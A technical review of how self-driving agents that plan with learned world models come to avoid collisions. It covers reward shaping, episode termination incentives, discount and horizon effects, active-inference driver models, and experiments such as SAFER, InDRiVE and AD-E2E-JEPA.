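# Unprogrammed collision avoidance in driving agents that plan with learned world models, and the internal representations behind it

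## How a driving agent plans with a learned world model, and where safety can enter

A world model is a network that learns to predict how a situation will change after a given sequence of actions. For a self-driving car, the situation is the traffic around the ego vehicle (the one the agent controls), and the actions are steering, throttle and brake commands. The agent can use these predictions to compare several manoeuvres before choosing one. This is appealing for safety because logs of competent driving contain few crashes, and letting a car learn about crashes by trial and error on public roads would be too dangerous.

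*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges that researchers do not agree on what a world model is or what it should predict. It credits Fei-Fei Li with the most influential recent attempt to classify them, which divides them into renderers (which generate pixels), simulators (which predict how states change) and planners (which propose actions). Whichever definition is used, a world model for collision avoidance has to take the ego vehicle's own actions as an input, because a model that only forecasts traffic cannot distinguish the future in which the car brakes from the one in which it does not.

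Many world models make their predictions in a compressed form. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the usual parts. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the situation. A memory carries information from earlier moments, since a single frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and a decoder can turn latent states back into observations for training or inspection. Running the dynamics network forward under a candidate sequence of actions produces an imagined rollout, a series of predicted latent states.

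### Policies, imagined practice and search

The simplest agent for comparison has no world model. It uses a policy, a network that maps the current situation directly to an action. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained a policy named Roach in CARLA, a driving simulator. Roach receives a bird's-eye image of its surroundings and outputs steering and acceleration commands. It learned by reinforcement learning over about ten million steps of simulated driving. Each step earned a reward, a number calculated with a formula that the researchers wrote. Training favours actions that lead to a high return, the discounted sum of future rewards. A second network learns to predict the return from the current situation, and that prediction is called the situation's value. No part of Roach predicts the next scene. If it brakes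 for a cyclist, it does so because braking in similar scenes was associated with a higher return during training.

Such a policy can also be trained inside a world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, whose policy learns only from imagined rollouts, and tests it on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft. Each rollout starts from a situation in the agent's stored experience and runs for 16 steps. At every step the world model predicts a reward and whether the episode continues, and a value network estimates the rewards beyond the last step. In its real environment, the agent follows the policy's output without lookahead, although the policy still takes latent states from the world model as input. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies the Dreamer family as "background planning". *Training Agents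 Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) adds Dreamer 4 to the family. In driving, Think2Drive trains its policy inside a latent world model, according to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The same survey warns that a model used to train a policy cannot also certify it, because training has fitted the policy to the errors an audit would need to find.

Alternatively, the agent can keep using the world model to imagine outcomes while the car drives. In model predictive control, a planner repeatedly proposes many action sequences, imagines a rollout for each, scores them and executes the first action of the resulting plan. An engineer can add a safety term to the scoring formula without retraining, whereas a trained policy has its designers' chosen crash penalty built into its weights and must be retrained to change it. However, searching for the highest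 score tends to find action sequences that the model overrates.

Some world models are not used to choose the ego vehicle's actions. Waymo uses one to generate camera and lidar data for testing its driving system, including replays that test whether the car could safely have kept driving where it actually yielded. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes such reusable simulators from models that train one particular driver by their function rather than their architecture. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists another use, in which a driving policy predicts future scenes only as an extra training signal. A simulator can reveal that an agent fails to avoid a collision, but explaining the failure requires examining the agent itself.

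### One decision, step by step

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-based planner and is a convenient running example because it documents every stage of a decision. The agent makes ten decisions a second.

SAFER starts from the last 1.6 seconds, divided into 16 steps. For each step, it has a bird's-eye image covering about 38 by 38 metres and six numbers describing its own speed and controls. The simulator draws the image from its internal records, so SAFER never has to recognise a car in a camera picture, which makes its task much simpler than real driving. The encoder turns each observation into a latent state of 256 numbers. The 16 latent states and the actions that led to them form the context.

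The planner then assembles 135 candidates, each a sequence of 16 acceleration and steering commands. One comes from the prior, a separate network that learned to copy an expert driver. Six are noisy copies of that proposal, and 128 are random variations on the planner's own previous plan. For each candidate, the world model predicts all 16 future latent states in a single pass. Small networks attached to the world model use these states to estimate the expected reward, the chance that the episode is still running, the value of the situation, and the probability that a collision has happened by each step.

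These readings go into one score:

J = Σₖ γᵏ Sₖ rₖ + γ¹⁶ S₁₆ V − 50 ρ̄

The sum runs over the 16 imagined steps, k = 0 to 15. Here rₖ is the predicted reward at step k, Sₖ is the predicted probability that the episode has survived until then, and γ = 0.985 is the discount. V is the predicted value of the last imagined state. At 6 m/s the car covers less than ten metres in the imagined 1.6 seconds, so nearly all the consequences of entering a junction affect the score only through V. The last term, the risk term, subtracts points for predicted collisions, and ρ̄ is the collision probability averaged over the 16 steps. Qu and colleagues chose the weight of 50 so that a collision predicted with certainty from the first step subtracts roughly the entire return of a good candidate.

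The planner keeps the 16 best candidates, averages them with more weight on higher scores, and samples 128 new variations around the average. The seven sequences based on the prior stay in the pool, so two rounds give 270 scored candidates. The average after the second round is the plan. The car executes the plan's first action for a tenth of a second and keeps the remainder only as a starting point for the next search. The planner never scores this final average as a candidate, and it can be worse than the best candidate by the same scoring. In principle, averaging a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right can produce a plan to drive straight on.

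### Where a designer can write safety in

The bluntest way to add safety is a hand-coded rule. CARLA's built-in Autopilot, which does no learning, checks a zone ahead of the car and releases the throttle and brakes fully if a pedestrian, a vehicle or a red light appears there.

A penalty in the reward marks an outcome as bad, and the agent has to learn how to prevent it. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and adds 25 for arriving. It also subtracts 15 for leaving the road, the same penalty as for hitting a cyclist, which may not have been intended.

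Reward shaping, a bonus or deduction for behaviour on the way to an outcome, is easier to overlook. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022), whose agent also learns a world model, has a 200-point collision penalty in its reward. The reward also includes a braking rule, which deducts 10 points at every step when the car ahead is less than 8 metres away and the brake is below 0.7. Roach's reward has a gentler version, which SAFER inherits. The agent earns points for matching a desired speed, and the Autopilot's hazard detector lowers that speed towards zero as an obstacle gets closer. Roach took this method from an earlier reward function, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), in its review of that function, calls the method "somewhat supervisory", which seems too mild a description.

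Roach's mistakes suggest how much the shaping matters. On multi-lane roads it slows down for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the detector counted them as obstacles during training. It also tends to collide after right turns, which Zhang and colleagues connect with the detector's sector of about 40 degrees, too narrow to reach vehicles and pedestrians on the right. The collision penalty applied in those cases too. Nobody retrained Roach without the detector, so this explanation is untested, but the mistakes suggest that Roach learned less from the penalty alone than from the rule.

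Roach and SAFER both learned from training episodes that end at the first collision (termination), after which the agent can earn no more reward. Each adds a penalty of one point plus the speed in metres per second, so the penalty for a crash at 8 m/s is nine points. After a collision, Roach's training also shifts the policy's actions over the preceding 100 steps towards braking. Roach's bird's-eye image shows pedestrians at twice their real size, which Zhang and colleagues say adds some caution, so safety can also enter through the input.

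Expert demonstrations specify behaviour by example. Qu and colleagues collected 22 million steps of simulated driving, much of it deliberately bad, and used Roach to label every state with the action it would have taken and the value it assigned. In one recording, a driver approaches a vehicle at 8.7 m/s, keeps accelerating and hits it 1.6 seconds later. Roach's label at the start of that stretch is to brake. Since SAFER's value estimates come from these labels, V measures how well Roach, as trained, would do from a given state.

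Finally, safety can enter through risk terms and constraints. SAFER's collision predictor learns from recorded collisions, and Qu and colleagues stress that no hand-written rule supervises it. However, they constrain its training so that braking harder does not raise the predicted risk. Hard braking coincides with danger in driving data, so a naive classifier could learn to treat braking as a cause of crashes. The constraint still relies on human knowledge about brakes, and that knowledge does not hold everywhere. In MetaDrive, a second simulator, the surrounding cars in these tests replay recorded motion without reacting, so a car that slows down can get hit from behind. There, Qu and colleagues switched the constraint off for the last stage of training.

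### Degrees of "unprogrammed"

Unprogrammed avoidance is avoidance of a hazard that no rule, penalty, constraint or demonstration in the agent's design specifies. Hardly any driving agent fully meets that standard, so it is more useful to ask how much the design specifies about the hazard.

| Degree | What the design gives away | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted response | What to do near the hazard | Emergency-brake rule, desired speed that falls near obstacles, expert's braking labels, braking constraint |
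| Priced outcome | That a collision is bad, and how bad | Collision penalty, risk term |
| Bare termination | That the episode ends | No penalty, but no further reward either |
| No signal | Nothing about collisions | A crash matters only if it slows or stops the car |

The degree to which avoidance is programmed depends on the most explicit signal that covers the hazard, so it can differ between hazards for the same agent. In Roach, a scripted response covers a car straight ahead. A pedestrian to the right after a turn is outside the detector's sector, which leaves only the penalty, the termination and the after-the-fact advice to slow down. Termination alone is a borderline case, because someone's decision to end episodes for collisions but not for potholes gives the agent some information, though far less than a penalty does. Even when no signal covers a hazard, a person still wrote the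 reward for making progress.

Qu and colleagues show SAFER driving at 5.9 m/s with a car stopped 16 metres ahead in its lane. The prior proposes nearly full throttle, and the collision predictor estimates a 58% chance that this would cause a crash within the horizon. The planner's plan is to hold the speed for 1.2 seconds and then brake, with a predicted risk below 0.1%. This plan scores 58.6, while the prior's proposal scores 42.0.

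The risk term supplies only 3.5 of the 16.6 points between the plan and the prior. The other 13.1 come from the predicted return, so the plan would beat the prior even without the risk term. The avoidance is still programmed, because the return includes the desired-speed rule. For the candidates that keep accelerating, the predicted reward turns negative 0.8 to 0.9 seconds ahead, before their collision probability passes one half at 1.5 to 1.6 seconds. The speed formula probably accounts for this. It gives a reward of 1 − |speed − desired speed| / 6, so a car moving at 8.3 m/s where the desired speed is zero gets about −0.38 per step even if it hits nothing. By the table, this is a scripted response with a penalized outcome added. The demonstrations were not enough by themselves, since the prior learned from the expert's labels and still heads for the stopped car.

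The scene doesn't show whether avoidance would still arise without the desired-speed rule, the penalties, the risk term and the expert's labels, when the agent has only its predictions and a reward for getting somewhere. It also doesn't show what inside the agent causes avoidance. The 13.1 points combine predicted reward, survival and value, and even a complete breakdown of the score would not show whether the latent state represents a stopped car itself or only a pattern that tends to accompany low reward. Researchers study that question with probes, which are small models that estimate a named quantity from the latent states, and with interventions, in which they deliberately change a state to see whether the driving changes too.

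## How maximising reward can produce avoidance without a rule

A driving agent can have an incentive to avoid crashes even without a desired-speed rule, a collision penalty, a risk term or an expert's labels. If a collision ends the episode, the agent receives no further reward, so a planner that adds up future reward will count the crash as a loss. The strength of this incentive depends on the discount, how far ahead the planner looks and the sign of the ordinary rewards, and some settings can remove it or even make crashing the option with the highest total reward.

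### What a collision costs when it ends the episode

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every 0.1-second step in which it moves, and 0 for every step in which it stands still. The discount is γ = 0.99, so a reward k steps ahead counts for 0.99ᵏ of its face value. Driving on forever is worth

V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 100.

Now a van starts to pull out of a side road. If the agent brakes, it is sure to avoid the van but loses 30 steps of reward, which leaves 0.99³⁰ × 100, or about 74. If it drives on and the van stops in time, it keeps the full 100. If it drives on and hits the van after 10 steps, it has collected ten rewards, worth about 9.6, and the episode is over. With a collision probability p, driving on is worth

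100 (1 − p) + 9.6 p = 100 − 90.4 p,

which falls below 74 when p exceeds about 29%. Above that risk, the planner brakes.

The agent has no rules about vans, brakes or safe distances. It needs only a world model that predicts that one future ends early, and a planner that compares total rewards. But a 29% risk threshold is very poor for a driver, and it rises with the reward lost to the manoeuvre. Easing off for half a second (5 lost steps) increases expected reward once the collision risk reaches about 5%, while waiting for six seconds does so only above 50%. The severity of a collision has no influence, since hitting a bollard and hitting a child both end the episode. Near misses carry no penalty either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the same weakness in simple collision penalties, which treat a narrow escape like careful driving.

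An explicit penalty P strengthens the incentive. If braking costs b steps and the crash would come after c steps, the agent brakes when

p > (1 − γᵇ) V / (γᶜ (V + P)).

With P = 100, a crash takes away 100 points of future reward and another 100 in penalty, so the threshold halves to about 14%. Lowering it to 1% would require a penalty of about 2,800.

Most published reward functions are not that strict. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares three trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that it could evaluate this way score the crash above staying parked. The other two score a certain crash below staying parked, but even under the stricter one, driving would score higher than staying parked for a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk 16- and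 17-year-olds in the United States. The reward in the van example also scores the crash higher, with 9.6 points for crashing and none for never moving. The same is true of any reward that gives points for progress and discourages collisions only by ending the episode.

A much larger collision penalty could fix this, but if it applies early in training, when the agent still crashes often, the agent may learn not to move at all. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

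Termination also gives the weakest incentive to avoid collisions early in training, when the agent drives worst. An agent that expects a 1% chance of crashing in every later step values its future at about 50 points instead of 100. A crash therefore loses it less reward, and its threshold for braking rises from 29% to about 39%.

### Discount, horizon and value

The discount looks like a technical setting, but here it decides how much a lost future weighs against a short delay. The van example gives very different results when only the discount changes:

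| Discount per 0.1 s step | Value of driving on | Collision risk above which the agent brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | None: it prefers even a certain crash |
| 0.985 | 67 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 29% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3% |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the ten rewards before the crash are worth 8.0, while all the rewards the agent could get after waiting are worth 4.3. SAFER's discount factor is 0.985, but its car loses far less reward by braking than the agent in the van example does, because the desired-speed rule rewards the car for standing still behind an obstacle.

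The planner's horizon matters even more. Suppose it plans 16 steps ahead, as SAFER does, with no value estimate for what comes later. A car that brakes for the van stands still throughout and scores 0. A car that is certain to crash after ten steps scores 9.6, and one that gets past scores 14.9. Braking scores lowest whatever the risk of a crash, so this planner never brakes for the van. Without a value estimate, it has to plan 44 steps ahead, or 4.4 seconds, before braking scores higher than even a certain crash.

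A value estimate at the horizon solves this in principle. After 16 steps the braking car has 14 steps left to wait, so the estimate should be 0.99¹⁴ × 100, or about 87 points. Discounting this over the 16 imagined steps gives 74 again. The crashed car gets no such addition because its episode has ended. In SAFER's score, the survival factor S₁₆ withholds the addition after a crash.

Avoidance of this kind therefore relies on the agent learning to predict that the collision will end the episode and to estimate that a car waiting at a junction can still earn high reward. If the value estimate for stationary cars is too low, the planner will drive into danger even when it predicts the crash perfectly. SAFER's value estimates, V, come from Roach, so removing the penalties and the desired-speed rule from the planner's own score would not remove them from V.

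Qu and colleagues argue that the return alone gives a collision too little weight, because the crash changes the reward of only one imagined step, the discount shrinks that change, and the result depends on how well the reward network handles a rare event. They therefore added the separate collision predictor. Their argument is convincing for the collision penalty, but less so for the later return the agent loses when a crash ends the episode. With SAFER's discount and a reward of at most 1 per step, a certain crash after ten steps forfeits up to 57 points of later return, whereas the risk term subtracts about 19. However, if the network that predicts whether the episode continues fails to predict the crash, most of the deterrent is lost.

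### When a crash costs little, or pays

Engineers often end episodes for reasons that have little to do with teaching avoidance. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) ends an episode when a car collides or drives off the road, partly because a real car probably could not recover from leaving the road. In early experiments, letting the simulation continue after a car left the road also slowed training, because untrained agents soon drove off and never came back. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists ending conditions among the choices that affect an agent's return estimates. An ending condition chosen for convenience can therefore change how much risk the agent accepts.

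If a collision does not end the episode, it reduces the reward only by delaying the car. In the van example, a crash that delays the car by less than about 3.4 seconds yields more reward than braking, even when the crash is certain, because the car earns ten rewards before it gets stuck. If the delay is five seconds, the agent brakes only when the risk of a crash exceeds 73%. If the car could push the van aside without losing speed, the agent would have no reason to brake.

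The incentive also weakens near the end of a trip. With only 20 rewarded steps left before the destination, the agent has little reward left to lose and brakes only when the collision risk exceeds 55%. A 50-point bonus for arriving lowers this threshold to 31%. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the underlying effect in an agent that earned nothing for arriving. The agent's predicted value fell as it approached its goal, because fewer steps remained in which to collect reward. The remedy was a reward for progress along the route.

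*CaRL* (2025) relies almost entirely on termination. At each step, its agent earns the percentage of the route it completes, reduced by other factors. Any of six infractions ends the episode. Collisions and red-light violations also subtract one point, while leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying from the route and blocking traffic carry no further penalty. The agent earns at most 100 points for a complete route, so a crash at the halfway mark loses it up to 50 points through termination and only one through the penalty.

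All of this assumes that ordinary driving earns positive rewards. If an engineer subtracts a constant from every reward, the difference between driving on and braking stays the same, but the relative cost of crashing changes completely:

| Reward per step: moving / standing | Drive on safely | Brake for 30 steps | Crash after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 100 | 74 | 9.6 |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | −26 | 0 |
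| −1 / −2 | −100 | −126 | −9.6 |

With the rewards in the middle row, the agent loses no reward by crashing and never brakes. With those in the bottom row, crashing is the best available outcome because it ends a series of negative rewards.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Ending the agent's interaction with the world is equivalent to moving it permanently into a state with zero reward, so an action that leads to certain termination has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids termination. If all rewards are negative, every alternative is worth less than 0 and the agent chooses termination. Shifting the ordinary rewards from positive to negative changes the agent's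 behaviour because the reward after termination stays at 0.

Martin and colleagues also point out that the agent needs no explicit representation of its own end to behave this way. By the same logic, a driving agent could avoid collisions because they lower its return, without representing a collision as such. But the theorems cover only termination that is certain and immediate, and the van example shows how much risk an agent may accept when a crash is possible but not certain.

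They also show that an idealised agent that has to learn about its environment during a single life becomes more confident that the environment is safe each time it survives a risk. It can never learn from its own death, the one event that would correct this belief. Driving agents in simulators avoid this problem because the episode restarts after a crash and the recorded data include the crash.

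Negative rewards are common in practice. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), an agent drives fixed routes in CARLA and loses points at every step for drifting from the path, pointing the wrong way, using the wrong lane and missing a target speed of 5. Progress earns points, but a stationary car loses at least five per step. A collision ends the episode and deducts 500 points, which before discounting equals 100 steps of losing five points. Without this penalty, termination could encourage collisions, because a car stuck in traffic could improve its return by hitting something and ending the episode.

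The termination argument does not apply to agents trained without a driving reward, since they have no future driving income to lose.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience, describes behaviour without a separate reward signal. An agent of this kind compares the observations that it expects from each plan with the observations that it prefers, and selects the plan with the lowest expected free energy. For a plan π, this quantity is

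G(π) = Σ_τ ( −E[ln p(o_τ)] − { H[o_τ] − E[H[o_τ | s_τ]] } ).

The sum runs over the imagined steps τ. s_τ is the predicted state of the traffic, o_τ is what the driver would observe in it, and E is an average over the agent's predictions. The distribution p(o) gives a high probability to the observations the agent prefers, so the average of ln p(o), called the pragmatic value, is high when a plan leads to those observations.

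The part in braces is the epistemic value, which measures how much the agent expects to learn from the plan. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy is large when the plan could lead to many different observations, and subtracting the second removes the variety that comes only from unreliable observation. For example, creeping forward to see past a parked lorry has high epistemic value.

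*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to simulate how people respond to sudden danger. The researchers work at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. Waymo already uses the model to compare its vehicles with human drivers, according to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026).

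The simulated driver estimates the motion of a vehicle ahead from how fast its image grows, and does not detect growth below a certain threshold. It then predicts 75 possible futures for that vehicle, randomly varying its acceleration and steering. At first it assumes the other driver will obey the rules, but it relaxes this assumption once the other driver breaks them. The simulated driver keeps to its current plan until it has enough evidence that the plan will end badly. It then searches for a new plan for the next six seconds, in ten rounds of 100 candidates each.

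Schumann and colleagues specified a preference for avoiding collisions, especially fast ones, but did not script whether the driver should brake or swerve in a given scene. They also specified preferences for keeping the initial speed, using gentle control inputs, and staying in the lane and on the road. A further preference for safety margins disfavours any position from which the driver could not avoid a crash if the other vehicle braked suddenly.

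The logarithm turns these preferences into penalties. The penalty in one imagined step is 1,250 points for braking at 5 m/s², 1,000 for driving on a lane boundary, and 10,000 for being in a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s. By the degrees of programming introduced earlier, a collision is a penalised outcome here, and the safety margin adds a form of shaping. The sum covers a fixed number of steps, so a crash does not stop later penalties from counting, as it would in an episode with termination.

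The epistemic value made little difference in these emergencies, except to response times behind a braking car. Schumann and colleagues accept that the model could do without it here and would then resemble ordinary model predictive control with uncertain predictions. So in the collision scenes, ln p(o) acts much like a reward.

### How closely the model matches human drivers

In the simplest scenario, the car ahead brakes hard. Schumann and colleagues ran 896 simulations with different speeds and gaps, and compared the braking with results pooled from earlier studies of human drivers. Like people, the model responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder in more urgent situations. In one run at 15 m/s with a 1.5-second gap, the model took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to abandon its plan and 0.2 seconds to move between the pedals. It collided only at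 the shortest gap, half a second, for which the earlier studies have no data.

In a harder scenario, an oncoming car cuts into the driver's lane. In a driving simulator, most people escaped towards the opposite lane when the car crossed at a steep angle, and steered towards the shoulder when the angle was shallow. At a medium angle, most of them crashed. The model reproduced this pattern and crashed in 82.3% of the medium-angle runs. Its median response times were close to the human ones, but it didn't reproduce people's earlier steering at shallow angles, where it steered at least half a second later than they did.

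These two comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because Schumann and colleagues adjusted thirteen parameters by hand to fit them. One sets how quickly evidence against the current plan builds up, and so largely determines the response times. Another sets the penalty for a collision, and even small changes to it made the fit much worse.

The third scenario is a better test because it was not used for tuning. A car turns right into the driver's lane without yielding, either from a standstill or while already moving. Each version had 26 human responses and 96 model runs. Like people, the model avoided most collisions with the car that started from a standstill but often hit the moving one. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. It hit the moving car slightly less often than people did, possibly because about a tenth of the people hit it without noticeably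 reacting.

Schumann and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which mattered. Without random variation, the model's predictions contained only one path for the other vehicle. The model responded slightly later behind a braking car, because its predictions no longer included the car braking even harder. In the other two scenarios it responded much sooner and avoided every collision.

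The oncoming car followed a fixed path and never reacted, so confidence in that path helped avoid a crash. If the car had turned back into its own lane, an early swerve towards that lane could have caused one. The result therefore does not show that ignoring uncertainty makes driving safer. Unlike people, the version without variation also swerved towards that lane at nearly every angle. Part of the human tendency to crash in these scenes thus seems to come from reasonable doubt about what the other driver will do.

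Limited planning also contributed to the collisions. When the full model considered ten times as many plans, its collision rate at the medium angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. Reacting at once did not work in every scene. A version that made a new plan at every step braked so early in the shallow-angle scene that it stopped, and could no longer move sideways when the oncoming car reached it.

These experiments test planning, not learning. Schumann and colleagues wrote the equations of vehicle motion, the amount of random variation, the expectations about traffic rules and the preferences themselves. With these in place, a search over imagined futures can choose among braking, swerving and waiting in a recognisably human way, without a rule that assigns a manoeuvre to each scene. The experiments don't show whether an agent could learn good enough predictions from data. Schumann and colleagues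 also ran ADAPT, a network that learned to predict trajectories from recorded traffic, in the scenario with the oncoming car. It matched human behaviour poorly, and they suspect that its training objective was too simple and that its data contained too few critical situations.

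## Experiments that leave safety out of the objective

A direct test of unprogrammed avoidance would leave out collision penalties, demonstrations and episodes that end at a crash, and then count collisions. None of the experiments below does all of this. Each removes some safety signals but keeps others, often outside the stated objective.

### Curiosity as the only reward

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) trained an agent with the DreamerV3 architecture in CARLA without any reward for progress, speed or safety. Its only reward was the variance among the predictions of eight small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state. Their predictions vary most in situations that the agent has rarely met, so the reward encourages it to seek unfamiliar ones. Training took 500,000 steps, about 14 hours of driving, in one small town with 5 to 20 other vehicles nearby.

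Khanzada and Kwon then froze the whole agent and tested it on four routes in that town and four in a town it had never seen. It succeeded in 75.7% of the drives in the familiar town and 73.2% in the new one. A success meant finishing within the time limit without hitting anything, crossing a lane marking, driving the wrong way or leaving the road. The agent received no route or destination, so these figures don't measure its ability to navigate.

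The results do not separate collisions from other failures, so the collision rate is unknown, but it is at most 24.3% of drives in the familiar town and 26.8% in the new one. The first version of the study, from March 2025, gives combined rates for collisions and lane departures of 35.5% and 35.9%, respectively. In that version, Khanzada and Kwon also penalised sharp steering during training. It also lists the same two figures for a DreamerV3 agent trained on a lane-following reward, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

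InDRiVE did end training episodes when the car collided, and also when it crossed a lane marking, left the road, drove the wrong way or stood still for a minute. The world model learned to predict these endings. The termination argument applies here too, because the novelty reward is a variance and so is never negative, which means that ending an episode early forfeits any novelty reward still to come, as it would with a reward for progress. InDRiVE belongs under bare termination among the degrees of programming, and its termination conditions covered nearly everything that the test later counted as a failure.

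Curiosity can also work against safety. Crashes are rare, so they may attract an agent that seeks unfamiliar situations, at least until its networks have trained on enough crashes for their predictions to agree. Khanzada and Kwon warn that novelty seeking alone can lead a car into more danger.

The agent also had few ways to avoid a collision. Khanzada and Kwon fixed the brake at zero, so the agent could slow down only by coasting. Steering around a stopped car would usually have meant crossing a lane marking, which also ended the episode, so the agent's best option was to release the throttle early.

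Two comparison agents with the same architecture but different forms of curiosity did worse. ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next state, succeeded in 48.6% of drives in the new town. RND, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, succeeded in 55.8%. Khanzada and Kwon conclude that disagreement produces a more transferable world model, but the reward formulas may also explain the gap. Of the three, only those for ICM and RND subtract a running average from the reward. If the rewards average about zero, an agent loses almost nothing when an episode ends, so the comparison agents may have had less reason to avoid crashes.

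The agent in InDRiVE plausibly learned to avoid collisions from their consequences, but the experiment lacks the control that would establish this: the same agent trained in episodes that continue after a collision.

Khanzada and Kwon also froze the world model and trained a new policy on it for 10,000 steps, this time with a large collision penalty. Success rose to 96.4% in the familiar town and 94.8% in the new one, compared with 92.1% and 88.4% for a DreamerV3 agent trained with the penalty for all 510,000 steps. So a world model can learn enough about traffic to support collision avoidance before collisions are penalized.

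### A reward for success and nothing else

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, tested a reward that specifies almost nothing about how to drive. The agent earns 1 point if it reaches the goal without a collision, and 0 otherwise. The collision condition adds little, because a collision ends the episode before the car can reach the goal. In the lane-following task, the car follows a winding rural road with no other traffic, so it can hit only scenery.

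The study's main method starts with a teacher, a DreamerV3 agent trained on a detailed reward that penalizes collisions, drifting from the lane and stalling. A student then learns its own policy from the success reward alone, but its world model has to match the teacher's latent states. Khanzada and Kwon call this distillation. The student never copies the teacher's actions or value estimates.

They also tried the success reward without a teacher, both alone and with hindsight experience replay. Hindsight replay takes a moment from a recorded drive and relabels a point the car reached shortly afterwards as the goal, so even a failed drive contains some successes.

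| Training signal | Success, training routes | Collisions per km, training routes | Success, new routes | Collisions per km, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed reward (the teacher) | 69.5% | 2.6 | 40.3% | 10.0 |
| Success reward only | 0% | 25.0 | 1.2% | 22.9 |
| Success reward with hindsight replay | 66.3% | 0.5 | 45.5% | 16.9 |
| Success reward with the teacher's world model | 92.5% | 0.4 | 49.5% | 9.7 |

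The agent hit something about every 40 metres when its only reward was for success. This fits the termination argument, since an agent that never reaches the goal has no future reward to lose.

The student's results are much better, but they are weak evidence for unprogrammed avoidance. The teacher was penalized for every collision, and that may have influenced which features of the scene its latent states preserve. The student was then trained to reproduce those states. Training a teacher without the collision penalty would show how much this matters.

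Hindsight replay gives a cleaner result, although Khanzada and Kwon treat it only as a baseline. The agent trained this way had no collision penalty, teacher or demonstrations. Once it could expect to reach some goals, its collisions on the training routes fell from 25 per kilometre to about 0.5. This is the section's best evidence that avoidance can be learned from consequences alone.

The result is still modest. An agent that learns to follow the road to its goal will avoid hitting roadside trees without learning anything about trees. On new routes, the collision rate rose to almost 17 per kilometre, higher than the teacher's.

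The finding also did not carry over to a task with another vehicle, in which the car has to overtake a slower one and return to its lane. With hindsight replay, the agent succeeded in 1.1% of drives on the training routes and had 17 collisions per kilometre. The student with the teacher's world model succeeded in 93.2% of drives on those routes, with 6.1 collisions per kilometre, about twice the teacher's rate. On new routes its success rate fell to 6.2%, with 27.3 collisions per kilometre. Overtaking requires a long series of correct actions before any reward, so an agent that rarely reaches the reward can expect to lose little of it by colliding.

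### Goals and labels from human driving

A planner can also use a target image instead of a reward. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on up to 70 hours of recorded driving. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it predicts the latent state of the next camera image from the recent images and the car's motion, without reconstructing the pixels.

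To plan, the system predicts the next four seconds for each of a fixed set of candidate paths and picks the path whose last predicted latent state is closest to that of a goal image. No part of this procedure explicitly accounts for collisions, and the system has no driving policy.

The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores the chosen path by multiplying four safety checks (at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights) by a weighted average of progress, comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. The planner scores 67.3 with 256 candidate paths and 72.9 with 8,192. Without the four safety checks, the scores are 84.1 and 86.5.

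Both sets of scores grade the same paths, and the planner pursues the same goal in every case, so the higher scores don't show how a planner would perform without safety constraints. The safety checks lower the scores by 14 to 17 points. The higher scores still include some credit for safety, through time to collision.

Most of the lost points come from leaving the drivable area, where the planner scores 82.0 and 86.0 out of 100, compared with 95.2 and 96.9 on at-fault collisions. The paths end on average about a metre to one side of where the human driver ended up, enough to put a wheel over a kerb. The planner also compares only the final image, so it doesn't penalize clipping something on the way if the car still arrives in the right place.

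The goal image explains the good collision score. It is the real camera image from four seconds later in the recording, after a human driver had dealt with whatever was on the road. If the driver stopped behind a lorry, the goal image shows the lorry from where the driver stopped. A planner that matches this image will stop too, whether or not its world model can predict a collision.

The other results fit this explanation. Increasing the number of candidates from 256 to 8,192 reduces the average distance to the human's final position from 4.0 to 2.8 metres and improves the collision score. Zhu and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate human driving, using part of the same network. It scored 97.7 on collisions and 85.4 overall without seeing the future image. So the planner copied avoidance from people through its choice of goal. A fairer test would use goals that a human driver did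 not reach safely, such as a view from beyond an obstacle.

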